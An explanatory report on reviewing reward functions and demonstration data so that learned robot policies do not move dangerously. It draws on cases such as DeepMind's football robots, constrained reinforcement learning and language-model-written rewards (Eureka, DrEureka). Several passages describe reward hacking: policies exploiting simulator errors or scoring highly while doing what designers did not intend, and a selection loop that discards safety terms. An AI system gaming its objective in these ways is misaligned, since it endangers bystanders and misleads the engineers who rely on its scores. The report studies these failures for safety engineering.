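# Reviewing reward functions and training data to prevent unsafe robot movement

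## How reward functions and training data shape a robot's movements

Assembly-line robots have traditionally repeated movements that an engineer programmed in advance. Many newer robots instead run a policy, a learned rule that determines the robot's next action from what it senses, such as camera images, joint angles and forces. The robot learns this rule either by trial and error against a numerical score or by copying recorded examples, so engineers influence its movements largely through the score and examples they choose. If the score leaves out how hard the robot may push, or if some of the examples are rough, the robot can learn to move dangerously even though no code specifies dangerous movement. Reviewing the score and examples is meant to find such faults before the robot works near people.

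Reinforcement learning and learning from demonstration go wrong in different ways. *A roadmap for AI in robotics* (Billard, Albu-Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) singles out both from the many AI techniques that roboticists have tried since the 1990s.

### Learning from a score

In reinforcement learning a policy improves by trial and error, so as to collect as much reward as possible. At each step the robot, or a simulated copy of it, takes in its sensor readings, the policy selects an action, the situation changes, and a reward function (a formula or a short program) assigns a number to what just happened. One recorded run of a policy, in simulation or on hardware, is a rollout. The return is the sum of the rewards over the run:

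G = r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Training adjusts the policy to increase the average return. Many algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, with γ usually a little below 1. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines the return this way. With or without discounting, a quantity that is not in the reward function can affect the policy only indirectly, for instance when a rough movement topples the robot and cuts off later reward.

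Real reward functions are often weighted sums of a dozen or more terms. The table in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control for an Inline Skating Humanoid Robot* (2026) gives a weight of 5 to matching the commanded forward speed and 6 to keeping the wheels spinning at that speed. It subtracts 4 for each joint beyond its limit and 1 for each unwanted contact above a small force, with further deductions for torque. These deductions are safety terms, the parts of a reward function that penalise dangerous quantities such as torque, force or collision. A reward function can include safety terms without being designed to protect bystanders. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, report that large or abrupt actions are commonly penalised because smoother policies carry over better from simulation to a physical machine.

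Designers also use reward shaping, which adds reward for behaviour they think helpful to the reward for the outcome itself. An arm rewarded only for reaching its target may flail for a long time before it gets there once, so designers also reward it for getting closer. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) does this for an arm that must reach a goal among pillars. The reward at each step is the distance by which the arm's tip has come nearer to the goal, multiplied by 1.0, or zero if the tip has moved away. Because moving away is not itself penalised, an arm that backed off and returned would be rewarded twice for the same progress. The main deterrent is a constant penalty per step. Without running the robot, a reviewer can calculate whether backing off and returning would increase the total reward.

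Reward hacking means scoring highly on the reward function without doing what its designer wanted. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a household robot whose owner cares equally about three rooms but rewards it only for cleaning the attic. The robot scores 1 for cleaning only the attic and 0 for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one.

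A movement is emergent when it comes from optimisation or imitation rather than from programming. Emergent movements aren't necessarily unsafe, and some are useful, such as a walking robot's learned gait. But they can surprise the people who wrote the reward. Skalse and colleagues cite a policy for Half-Cheetah, a simulated running figure that researchers use as a standard test. The policy learned to cartwheel and beat earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator.

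### A cup, two handovers and a penalty

In a hypothetical example, a robot arm earns 10 points for handing a person a cup and loses 1 point for every second it takes. It can do this gently, in 4 seconds with a peak contact force of 50 newtons, or violently, in 1 second with a peak of 400 newtons, about the weight of 40 kilograms. A safety term subtracts a fixed amount for each newton of peak force above 100.

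| Reward function | Gentle (4 s, 50 N) | Violent (1 s, 400 N) |
|---|---|---|
| No force penalty | 6 | 9 |
| 0.005 per newton above 100 N | 6 | 7.5 |
| 0.02 per newton above 100 N | 6 | 3 |

With the weaker penalty, the violent handover still scores higher. It saves three seconds, worth 3 points, and exceeds the force limit by 300 newtons, so the penalty changes the ranking only if it is above 3/300, or 0.01 points per newton. A reviewer who checks only that a safety term exists would approve the dangerous reward in the middle row.

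Even the scoring in the bottom row can favor an unsafe movement. If the arm could also finish in 2 seconds with 150 newtons, that movement would score 10 − 2 − 1 = 7 and beat the gentle one, although it breaks the 100-newton limit. Comparing two movements chosen in advance shows only which of those two scores higher, and training tries many others.

*ContactRL* (2025) reports a real counterpart to the cup example, in which a robot learns to make contact with a person during shared work. The policy rewarded only for reaching the target earned the highest cumulative reward of the versions compared, but its contacts exceeded 50 newtons in 52% of rollouts. Adding a force term reduced that to 13% without changing the completion time, so the force term alone didn't eliminate violations. Adding terms for jerk (sudden changes in acceleration) and proximity reduced the figure to 0.2%, with a median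 peak force below 10 newtons. In one respect, this problem was easier than the cup example, because the policy could eliminate much of the excess force without slowing down. The experiment covers a single task, and its results don't show what reward weights another robot needs.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, work out how large a penalty has to be in a deliberately small model. The agent can reach an unsafe state in one step or a safe goal in two, and each step costs 1. If the unsafe state carries no extra penalty, the best-scoring policy goes straight there, because losing 1 beats losing 2. The choice reverses once the penalty exceeds 2. For the general case they derive a threshold,

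min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D / C}

where R_min and R_max are the smallest and largest rewards in the task, D is the longest expected time that any policy takes to finish a run, and C measures how far the choice of policy changes the chance of finishing safely. In the small model D is 2 and C is 1, which gives −2. If the reward for entering an unsafe state lies below the threshold, they prove, every best-scoring policy also keeps the probability of ending there as low as possible.

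The theorem is of limited help with a real robot. Nangue Tasse and colleagues describe D and C as hard to estimate from experience. The proof covers unsafe states that end the run, whereas contact force varies by degree. It also concerns the best possible policy, which training may never find. A designer can't simply choose an enormous penalty either. In *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018) note that low collision penalties can lead to reckless movements and high ones can discourage the robot from exploring at all.

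In preliminary runs for *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, where a collision ended the attempt, a policy trained to move an arm among pillars without the paper's extra obstacle-avoidance term ended up colliding 100% of the time. The reason may be the same as in the small model, where crashing early stops the per-step penalty, but this is conjecture. Unlike a physical arm, the simulated arm in the paper's final design can pass straight through a pillar and still reach the goal, with a penalty of 0.2 for every step it spends inside.

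Weights are also easy to misread unless the reviewer knows the typical size of the quantities they multiply. The humanoid-walking reward in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises landing force with a weight of 0.001, while its weights for walking forward go up to 3. If force is measured in newtons, a 500-newton landing subtracts 0.5 from the reward, which is more than many other terms in the table are likely to contribute.

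The shape of a reward term also matters. *GentleHumanoid* (2025) deducts a fixed amount once contact force exceeds a safety margin by more than 10 newtons. This deduction has a weight of 6, while the two terms that reward tracking a reference force and reference dynamics have a weight of 2 each. The deduction is the same whether the force is just over the threshold or 300 newtons over it, so above the threshold any incentive to press less hard has to come from the other terms.

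### From simulation to hardware

Most of this trial and error takes place in simulation, because learning by failure would destroy too many robots and, in some settings, endanger people. Sim-to-real transfer means training a policy in simulation and then running it on a physical robot. Every simulator differs from reality somewhere. Aljalbout and colleagues list these differences, two of which are directly relevant to safety. Simulators reduce contact between bodies to simplified models such as points and springs, and they usually represent humans as simple figures with predefined motions. A policy can also earn its score by exploiting a simulator's errors, and running that policy on hardware may endanger the robot and anyone near it. In the cup example, a reviewer would have to check whether a simulated force of 50 newtons would also be 50 newtons on a real wrist.

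Domain randomisation is a common remedy. Engineers vary friction, mass, delays and other settings during simulated training so that the policy learns to cope with a range of conditions, in the hope that it will also cope with real ones. This makes the policy more robust at whatever behaviour the reward function reinforces, so under the 0.005 penalty it could just as well produce a violent handover that works across the varied conditions.

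### Learning from recordings

A demonstration is a recording of a person or machine doing a task, which then serves as an example to imitate. Often a person steers the robot by remote control while it logs its own camera images and movements. The usual training method, behaviour cloning, makes the recorded actions more probable under the policy. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, write the quantity to minimise as the average over all recordings of

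−Σ log π(aₜ | o≤ₜ, l)

where π is the policy, aₜ the recorded action at step t, o≤ₜ everything the robot had observed up to then, and l the written instruction. There is no reward in this formula and no place for a safety term. A rough recording counts exactly as much as a careful one.

Suppose the hypothetical arm had learned from recorded handovers, one in ten of them violent, and nothing in the images or the instruction showed beforehand which ones would be violent. A policy that fitted the recordings perfectly would then be violent about one time in ten. If no recording showed a person pulling their hand away, the data would not determine how the arm responds when someone does.

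Vision-language-action models, which are large models that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements, have made training on demonstrations more prominent. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh et al., 2025) restricts the name to systems that generate control commands directly, which excludes models that only choose from a set of ready-made skills. Developers typically start with a model already trained on images and text from the internet, then train it further on demonstrations. According to *LA4VLA* (2026), each demonstration typically contains images, a sequence of actions and an instruction that states the goal. That list doesn't include contact force, so a reviewer may be unable to tell from the recordings whether a handover used 50 newtons or much more.

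Imitation can also produce emergent failures. Li and colleagues warn that a policy can learn accidental associations between what the robot saw, what the instruction was and how the robot moved, and that these may later lead to unsafe behaviour. This can happen even when no single recording looks wrong. Billard and colleagues describe systems that combine imitation with reinforcement learning. Some use demonstrations to give reinforcement learning a head start. Others infer the reward function from demonstrations, so a fault in the recordings can end up in the reward function.

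### Reward, data and behaviour

Reward review means checking a reward function for behaviour it would wrongly favour, by reading, calculation or trial. A reviewer can catch the 0.005 penalty before training starts, but can't establish whether training will produce the violent handover or how hard the physical arm will press.

Data review means checking a training dataset for unsafe, wrong or missing examples. A reviewer can find a violent recording, or notice that no recording shows a person pulling a hand back. It is much harder to predict from the data how the policy will act in situations that fall between the recorded ones.

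The trained policy's behaviour has to be inspected separately, using rollouts. A force sensor on the cup registers 400 newtons whether the cause was a weak penalty, a bad recording or an error in the simulator. But a test covers only the situations that the testers set up, and a test in simulation is informative only to the extent that its results match those on hardware. The choice of measure also matters. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that two policies with the same success rate can differ considerably in robustness, and that some of the failures behind that rate may be critical in real use. If success means only that the person ends up holding the cup, the gentle handover and the violent one both count as successes.

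## Football robots that broke their own knees

Researchers at Google DeepMind trained small two-legged robots to play one-on-one football, and some of the movements the robots learned broke gears in their knees. *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Moran et al., 2023) describes the damage and how the team changed the reward to reduce it. The robot, a Robotis OP3, is 51 cm tall, weighs 3.5 kg and has 20 motorised joints. Two robots play on a 5 by 4 metre pitch while cameras track them and the ball. The policy outputs a target angle for each joint 40 times a second.

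The researchers trained the robot's policy entirely in simulation. They first trained one policy to score against an opponent that fell over almost at once, and another to get up from the floor. They then trained a single policy that started from both skills and improved by playing against earlier copies of itself. The scoring training alone took 580 days of simulated time, which parallel simulations compressed into 158 hours. Training also included domain randomisation and random pushes, and policies trained without them fell every step or two on hardware.

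A goal earned 1000 points, and shaping terms rewarded forward speed and speed towards the ball. When the researchers removed the forward-speed term, the robot didn't learn to score. With the term included, the real robot walked at 0.57 metres per second, against 0.20 for a hand-written walking program, and got up in 0.93 seconds instead of 2.52.

### Broken gears and a forward lean

Fast gaits and kicks put too much stress on the knees whenever a foot struck the ground or the ball, which broke gears. The policy also tended to make the robot lean forward as it walked. Leaning made the gait faster, but it often caused real robots to lose their balance and fall.

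Haarnoja and colleagues describe three remedies. They restricted the angles the policy could command at each joint, mainly to stop the limbs from hitting one another. The knee could still move through about 137 degrees, so this restriction probably did little to protect its gears. To protect the knees, they added a penalty on torque peaks above 5 newton-metres (Nm), summed over time. To discourage the lean, they added a reward for keeping the body within 11.5 degrees of upright. The reward shrinks beyond that angle and reaches zero at about 23 degrees.

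The supplementary material gives these weights for the full match:

| Reward term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Scoring a goal | 1000 |
| Forward speed, per metre per second | 0.1 |
| Speed towards the ball, per metre per second | 0.05 |
| Being on the ground, out of bounds or in the goal area | −0.5 |
| Knee torque | −0.01 |
| Upright posture | 0.02 |

A goal is scored at most once in a match, whereas the small reward terms apply 40 times a second. Leaning beyond 23 degrees forfeits 0.02 points per time step, as much as the robot earns for 0.2 metres per second of forward speed. A steep lean therefore increases the total from those two terms only if it makes the robot more than 0.2 metres per second faster, which is over a third of its measured walking speed. A smaller gain in speed would be enough if walking faster also led to earlier goals. How much smaller is hard to calculate, because the part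 of the training algorithm that estimated future reward used a scale from −150 to 150, far short of the 1000 points for a goal.

The description of the knee penalty is inconsistent. The main text counts only peaks above 5 Nm, while the supplementary table describes a penalty equal to the whole torque at the knees. A steady 4 Nm would incur no penalty under the first definition and 0.04 points per step under the second, equal to the reward for 0.4 metres per second of forward speed. A reviewer would need the code to know which version the robots trained on. The 5 Nm threshold makes sense only for impacts, since the simulated motors could exert at most 4.1 Nm on their own.

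Haarnoja and colleagues report that policies trained with both added terms "rarely broke knee gears", but they give no breakage counts from before or after the change. They didn't test the reward with either term removed because they considered both necessary for transfer to hardware. During the project they also fitted bumpers to the robots and modified the hip joints to spread loads more evenly, which makes it harder to credit the reward with any general improvement in durability. The upright term didn't completely stop the final policy from leaning forward as it walked, and the robot fell in 3 of 13 turning trials. The hand-written program stayed up in all 10 of its trials but turned at a quarter of the speed.

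Breakage figures exist for a different machine, a one-legged hopping robot weighing 12.45 kg. *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes training it to do front flips. The first reward already penalised hard contact with the ground, yet a gear in the ankle broke on landing from the second flip. Reducing the impact at the foot didn't reliably protect the gear, because the ankle linkage can redistribute the force. The researchers then penalised the estimated load on the transmission. With the new policy, the robot landed on a corner of its foot and rolled, and it completed eight flips without a breakage.

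Eight flips are too few to show that the failure rate is low. If the gear had a one-in-ten chance of breaking on each flip, it would still survive eight flips 43% of the time. The estimated peak load, which fell from about 21 to 17 Nm, is more informative, although Kang and colleagues inferred it from the joint's acceleration and did not measure it directly.

### What a reader of the reward could have foreseen

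Without the two added terms, the football reward covered goals, speed, fouls, staying on the pitch and staying off the floor. A reviewer could have noticed that it rewarded speed but had no term for the load on any joint. This would have justified a general warning about mechanical damage, but not a prediction that the knees would fail, because knee failure depended on how much load the real gears could withstand. The simulation used idealised motors and had no gears that could break.

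A simulated test could have partly answered the question. The simulator could calculate the knee loads that the penalty later used, so an engineer could have recorded them in rollouts and compared them with the strength of the gears before any robot walked. The engineer would have needed a reliable figure for that strength, and Haarnoja and colleagues don't explain how they chose 5 Nm.

The lean would have been much harder to foresee from the reward, which already discouraged falling. During scoring practice, a fall ended the run, so the policy could earn no further reward. In simulation, the policy could evidently lean without falling often enough to reduce its total reward. The problem came from the difference between the simulated robot and the real one, and it became apparent only on hardware.

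A real robot can also hit the ground harder than its simulation predicts when the reward does include force. Kim, Berseth and colleagues (2023), in *Torque-based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Task-and-Robot Agnostic Learning on Bipedal Robots*, trained a human-sized robot of about 100 kg with reward terms for contact force and torque. Under a policy that set target joint angles, as DeepMind's did, the real robot's feet hit the ground with about 1800 newtons, compared with less than 1400 in simulation. Another policy, which controlled motor torque directly, produced similar forces in both. A reviewer relying on the first policy's simulated forces would have underestimated the real impact by more than a fifth.

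### Penalties and constraints

Other rewards can outweigh both of the terms DeepMind added. Haarnoja and colleagues found the terms' weights through an extensive search and suggest that constrained reinforcement learning might do better. In that approach, the designer sets a limit, such as a maximum torque, and training searches for the highest-return policy that stays within it. In principle, rewards for speed then can't make up for overloading a joint.

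In practice training usually enforces such limits less strictly. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, tested constraints on Solo-12, a light four-legged robot whose motors should not exceed 3 Nm. Whenever the simulated robot breaks a limit, their method cancels a fraction δ of all the reward still to come:

δ = p × (size of the violation / largest recent violation)

The ratio is capped at 1, so p is the largest fraction that a violation can remove. p is 1 for limits that the policy must never break. For other limits, including the torque limit, p rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training.

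Suppose a goal is worth 1,000 points, and a football robot scores with half of its gentle kicks and 90% of the kicks that damage its knee. The gentle kick is then worth 500 points on average and the damaging kick 900. A penalty of 0.01 per newton-metre on a brief torque peak would hardly change that comparison. Cancelling a quarter of future reward (δ = 0.25) lowers the damaging kick's value much more, to 675 points, but that is still higher than the gentle kick's. The gentle kick becomes the better choice only when δ is above about 0.44.

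Making every limit absolute doesn't work either. When Chane-Sane and colleagues set p to 1 for all constraints, the robot learned nothing, probably because an untrained robot breaks some limit at almost every moment and so never receives any reward to learn from. With the graded version, the simulated robot exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% for another constraint-based method that the team reproduced. The real robot also exceeded the limit 0.5% of the time, averaged over stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body, and it got past the obstacles in 79% of attempts. There was still some trade-off between performance and safety. A variant that also treated following the commanded speed as a constraint succeeded in 91% of attempts but broke the torque limit 1.7% of the time.

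Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, compared penalties with constraints more directly, using the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot. They set limits on how abruptly the joints could move and counted how often each policy exceeded them in simulation:

| Training method | Steps over a limit | Reward for following the commanded speed |
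|---|---|---|
| One smoothness penalty | 5.1–7.9% | 39.0 |
| Two smoothness penalties | 0.15–0.31% | 36.0 |
| Separate constraints for upper and lower body | 0.10–0.16% | 35.0 |

The policy with the weakest penalty earned the most reward for following the commanded speed but broke the limits most often, which is the trade-off that critics of penalties describe. The better-designed penalties worked nearly as well as the constraints, even though those policies had never trained against the numerical limits. The constraints had a clearer advantage on the real robot. With them, commands to the upper body changed less than half as abruptly as with the two penalties, and when the robot carried a 1.2 kg load, an operator had to intervene only in the comparison runs. The walking measurements came from only three runs per method, and the limits concerned smoothness rather than the point at which parts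 break.

Constraints may help reviewers mainly because they are easier to read than reward weights. A reviewer can compare a limit of 3 Nm with the motor's data sheet, but a weight of 0.01 means little without the rest of the reward. Constraints can also shorten the reward. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023) reports training several legged robots with only one reward coefficient left to tune. Somebody still has to choose the limits, though. Panchal and colleagues set theirs by hand from the recorded movements of an ordinary walking policy, and they note that different hardware may need new ones.

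Some limits are beyond the policy's control. DeepMind's software cut off any command outside the permitted range of joint angles, regardless of the reward it might have earned. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) points out that a simulator can likewise cap motor torque, but not the force from the ground. The force at landing depends on how the whole body meets the floor, so the policy has to learn to keep it low. This type of load damaged the OP3's knees.

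### Safety terms that are now usual

Safety terms have become routine in the rewards of humanoid robots. All eight papers in a non-systematic sample from 2025 and 2026 penalise abrupt changes in the policy's commands and high motor torque, and at least six also penalise joints that go beyond their range. Their tasks vary widely. *Push the Limit* (2026) covers sprinting, *SignBot* (2025) covers sign language, and *Humanoid SRL* (2026) covers walking with extra limbs. In *CLOT* (2026) and *Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation Using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a person steers the robot remotely. *ULC* (2025) and *Learning Versatile Humanoid Manipulation with Touch Dreaming* (2026) combine walking with handling objects, and *Visible-Reachable Workspace for Perception-Aware Humanoid Design* (2026) concerns the design of the robot's body.

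| What the term penalises | Examples of weights |
|---|---|
| Joint beyond its range | 5 in *Push the Limit*; 10 in *CLOT* and *SignBot* |
| Abrupt change in commands | 0.1 in *Push the Limit* and *SignBot*; 3 in *Humanoid SRL* |
| Motor torque | 0.01 near the limit in *Push the Limit*; 0.25 in *Humanoid SRL* |
| Collision | 30 in *CLOT* |
| Run that ends early, for example in a fall | 200 in *CLOT* |

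A larger weight does not always mean a larger penalty, because the papers use different formulas. *Humanoid SRL* divides torque by the motor's limit before squaring it, so the penalty for a motor at full torque is 0.25 points. *Visible-Reachable Workspace for Perception-Aware Humanoid Design* has a weight of only 0.002 but squares the number of newton-metres above half the limit. For a motor with a limit of 100 Nm, the penalty at full torque would be 0.002 × 50², or 5 points, 20 times as much.

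Reward functions also commonly penalize leaning. The miniature humanoid, the closest of these robots to the OP3 in size, was trained with a penalty weight of 5 for tilting its body and a weight of 2 for following the commanded speed.

The usual torque terms might not have saved the OP3's knees either. They generally measure the torque the motor exerts, and a motor can stay within its limit while a landing overloads the gears behind it. *SafeFall* (2025), which trains humanoids to fall with less damage, therefore separately penalises contact force, motor torque and the reaction force inside each joint, with thresholds taken from hardware specifications. *OmniXtreme* (2026) adds a penalty when the Unitree G1's knees absorb too much power while braking, as they would in a hard landing. The ankle gear of Kang and colleagues' hopping robot broke even though its reward penalised both motor torque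 and ground impact.

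## Reward functions written by a language model for a walking robot

Haarnoja and colleagues needed an extensive search to find the weights for their football robots' reward. Engineers usually find such weights by repeatedly training a policy, watching what it does and adjusting the reward. A language model that writes code can do much of this work. *Eureka* (2023) describes a method for this in simulation, and its successor, DrEureka, applied it to a real four-legged robot. When the researchers left safety out of the instructions, the language model wrote a reward that made the robot run faster in simulation, but the real robot fell on its face at the starting line.

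### How the loop selects a reward

A person gives Eureka a description of the task, the simulator's source code and a fitness function, which is a program that scores a finished policy on the task. The method then repeats four steps:

1. The language model writes several reward functions as code.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a policy in simulation with each of them.
3. The fitness function scores each policy.
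4. The best reward function and its score go back into the prompt, along with training statistics, and the language model writes a new batch.

After the last round, Eureka outputs the reward function whose policy scored highest in any round. Generating several candidates matters because their quality varies widely. In one round recorded in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), the best of eight reward functions produced a policy that pressed a simulated button 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never pressed it.

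The fitness function determines which reward the loop keeps, and it usually measures only success at the task. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, point out that a policy can often score higher in simulation by overdriving the motors or moving unnaturally. A torque penalty discourages overdriving, so policies trained with one tend to score lower, and the loop tends to discard the rewards that produced them. The loop can therefore select against safety terms even if the language model writes them.

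The effect shows up in the numbers for the running task. Its fitness function adds up the following score over every step of a run:

exp(−(v − 2)² / 0.25)

where v is the robot's forward speed and 2 metres per second is the target. Policies trained on the final reward averaged 1.70 metres per second in simulation when the prompt included a safety instruction and 1.83 when it didn't. At a steady pace, these speeds would earn 0.70 and 0.89 points per step. Had the two rewards competed in the same round, the loop would probably have kept the one that made the real robot fall.

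The training statistics can also put safety terms at risk. In an example log from Ma and colleagues, the language model receives standing advice to rescale, rewrite or discard any reward term whose value hardly changes during training. A joint-limit term may hardly change because the policy never exceeds the limit, so a language model that followed the advice could delete a safety term that was working.

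This pressure doesn't remove every safety term. The final reward written without the safety instruction still penalised abrupt commands and rotation of the body. A student course project at Stanford University, which is weak evidence, measured commands but not forces in two simulated arm tasks and found mixed effects. Eureka-style revision reduced the share of excessively large commands in both tasks, from 34% to 16% and from 16% to 12%, but jerky movements became rarer in one task and more common in the other.

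### Adding safety to the prompt

Ma and colleagues put the safety requirements into the task description, so that the language model balances all the terms while it writes the reward. They reject adding safety terms by hand after the loop finishes, because somebody would have to define the terms and the additions might overwhelm the rest of the reward.

For the running task, they wrote that "the policy should be as steady and stable as possible with minimal action rate", where action rate is how quickly the robot's commands change. They also asked for a torso height near 0.34 metres, an upright body, smooth leg movements and joints that stay within their limits.

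This changes the rewards that the language model proposes, but the fitness function still measures only speed, so the loop will still tend to select the proposed reward that restricts speed the least. A designer could also reject any policy that exceeds a torque limit in simulation before comparing the speeds of the rest. That would apply the idea behind constrained reinforcement learning to the choice of reward.

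With suitable instructions, the loop can strengthen a safety term. In another of the team's tasks, the robot had to balance on a yoga ball, and the prompt included an instruction to penalize jittery actions that might burn out the motors. The first reward function penalized abrupt changes in commands with a weight of 0.1. Given the training statistics, the language model raised this weight to 0.5 and also changed the reward for height. The average task score during training rose from 115 to 407. The average change in commands per step, calculated by dividing the logged penalty by its weight and the length of the run, was 3.0 at the end of training with the first reward function and 1.8 with the second. In this task, safer movement probably also improved performance, since jerky leg movements make it harder to stay on a ball.

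### Results on a five-metre track

Ma and colleagues used GPT-4 to write the rewards and trained all the running policies entirely in simulation. They then tested the policies on a Unitree Go1, a small commercial robot with four legs and 12 motorised joints, and measured how fast and how far it ran along a 5-metre track in their laboratory.

| Who wrote the reward | Domain randomisation | Real speed (m/s) |
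|---|---|---|
| Language model without safety instruction (Eureka) | None | 0.00 |
| Language model with safety instruction | None | 1.21 |
| Language model with safety instruction | Ranges chosen by people | 1.35 |
| Language model with safety instruction (DrEureka) | 16 sets of ranges chosen by the language model | 1.66 on average, 1.83 at best |
| People | Ranges chosen by people | 1.32 |

The gap between Eureka's 0.00 metres per second and DrEureka's 1.66 overstates the effect of the safety instruction, because Eureka also trained without domain randomisation. DrEureka's reward without randomisation is a closer comparison, and it reached 1.21. The difference is still large, but the experiment compared only one final reward function for each prompt. Language models give different answers to the same prompt, so the experiment can't show how often the instruction would determine whether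 the robot runs or falls.

The comparison with human engineers is less clear. With the same randomisation ranges, the language model's reward and the human-written one gave nearly the same speed, 1.35 and 1.32 metres per second, so DrEureka's advantage seems to come mostly from its randomisation ranges. The human-designed policy's speed also varied widely between trials, with a standard deviation of 0.44, and that policy had learned to follow a range of commanded speeds, while the others trained only for 2 metres per second. DrEureka's speed of 1.83 is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best of 16 sets of ranges using the same track tests that measured the speed.

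Before it reached the track, the failed policy had already learned in simulation to run with three feet and its hip dragging along the ground. Anyone who watched a single simulated rollout could have rejected it. Its simulated speed did not reveal the problem, since it was the faster of the two policies.

### What the reward code leaves out

Ma and colleagues print the final reward functions, so it's possible to check what a reviewer could have learned from them. Without the safety instruction, the reward for running was

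exp(−(v − 2)² / 2) − 0.25 × d − 0.25 × ω

where d is the change in the robot's commands since the previous step and ω is the speed at which its body rotates. The formula contains nothing about the height of the torso, its tilt or which parts of the robot touch the ground. A reviewer could have noticed that a robot dragging its hip would lose nothing for its posture, though not that training would find this particular gait.

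With the safety instruction, the language model multiplied five factors instead of adding terms:

exp(−|v − 2|) × exp(−5 × |h − 0.34|) × exp(−5 × g) × L × exp(−0.1 × d)

Here h is the torso's height in metres, g measures how far the body is from upright, and L is 0 if any joint is outside its range and 1 otherwise. Since the factors are multiplied, a joint outside its range makes the reward for that step zero, however fast the robot is running. Breaking the limit could still increase the total reward if it led to enough extra reward at later steps.

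The exponents also make the trade-offs easy to read. A torso that is 1 centimetre too high or too low lowers the reward as much as running 0.05 metres per second too slowly. An increase of 1 in d lowers it as much as running 0.1 metres per second too slowly.

The safer reward penalises abrupt commands less. Speeding up from 1.70 to 1.83 metres per second offsets an increase in d of 1.3 under the second formula but only 0.12 under the first, assuming that both measure d in the same way. The robot that fell had therefore trained with the stronger smoothness penalty, but its reward had no terms for posture. A reviewer who checked only for the presence and weight of a smoothness term would have ranked the less safe reward higher.

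Each factor in the second formula corresponds to something in the prompt. The language model turned the request into code and set the weights, but added no safety considerations. The human-written reward for the same task also penalises motor torque, collisions and joint acceleration, which appear in neither the prompt nor the generated code.

The same thing happened with a robot hand that had to rotate a cube. The human-written reward penalised motor torque and mechanical work, while the generated reward penalised neither. For the yoga ball, the prompt even suggested a suitable scale for a torque term in case the language model included one, but the final reward penalised large and abrupt commands and not torque. The written safety instruction is therefore one of the most useful things to review in this kind of system, because it is short, a person wrote it, and anything missing from it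 may well be missing from the reward.

Generated code can also look safer than it is. The cube reward sets a constant called `angular_velocity_penalty_coefficient` to −2.5, but no later line uses it. It also caps the reward for rotation at 2.5, although that reward can never exceed 1.25. Someone skimming the constants would see a penalty and a cap, but neither has any effect. Reviewers can quickly catch such errors by calculating the reward for a few invented situations and checking that each safety term changes the result.

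### The simulator's settings need review too

A good reward was not enough to make the Go1 run safely, so DrEureka also uses the language model to choose the domain randomisation ranges, such as how slippery the simulated ground can be. To find bounds for these ranges, the method changes one physical setting at a time, leaves the others at their defaults and records the lowest and highest values at which the first trained policy still performs well enough. The language model then chooses ranges within those bounds.

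| Setting | Values tried | Values the policy tolerated | Example of a chosen range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Added mass | −10 to 10 | −5 to 5 | −2 to 2 |
| Shift in centre of mass | −10 to 10 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Motor strength (1 = normal) | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.75 to 1.75 |
| Change in gravity | −10 to 10 | −1 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |

Ma and colleagues then repeated the experiment without the tolerance test. In one version the language model was given only the names of the settings, and in another it was given the broad ranges from the table's second column. The reward function stayed the same, including the parts that came from the safety instruction. In both versions, 15 of the 16 policies showed what the researchers call "jerky and dangerous behavior" on the real robot. Many immediately triggered the circuit that cuts power to protect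 the motors. The researchers counted these runs as zero, and the reported averages imply that the one remaining policy in the first version covered the whole track at about 1.4 metres per second.

Several of the broad ranges make no physical sense. Gravity is normally −9.8 metres per second squared, so adding 10 would make the robot fall upwards. If the simulator measures distance in metres, as is usual, a shift of 10 would put a small robot's centre of mass far outside its body. A reviewer could spot such values without knowing reinforcement learning.

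Less extreme ranges can also make a robot push too hard. When Ma and colleagues trained on the full range of tolerated values, the robot ran at 1.43 metres per second but exerted more torque at its hips than with the language model's narrower ranges. They blame the wide friction range in particular. A policy that must cope with both ice-like and extremely grippy ground may learn to use more force than ordinary ground requires. Reviewing the reward alone would have missed this, because both sets of policies trained on the same reward function.

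Policies with badly chosen ranges also had trouble learning in simulation, which gave some warning. But each policy trained under different conditions, so their simulated scores were not directly comparable. Ma and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that DrEureka has no method for choosing which policies to deploy. They tried all 16 on the real robot, which is reasonable with a small robot in a laboratory but would be much riskier with a large machine near people.

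### Checking a reward before training on it

Training a policy for every candidate reward is expensive, so researchers have looked for quicker checks. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, use recorded runs from earlier rounds. Their system, CARD, calculates what each run would have earned under a new reward function. Ideally, every successful run should earn more per step than every failed run:

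lowest average among successful runs > highest average among failed runs

CARD accepts a reward if more than 80% of the comparisons are correct. Otherwise, it skips training and tells the language model what went wrong. The first round has no recorded runs to compare, so the first reward goes straight to training. On 10 of 12 simulated arm tasks, policies trained this way did about as well as or better than policies trained on expert-written rewards. CARD also processed about 14,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), compared with 663,000 for Eureka.

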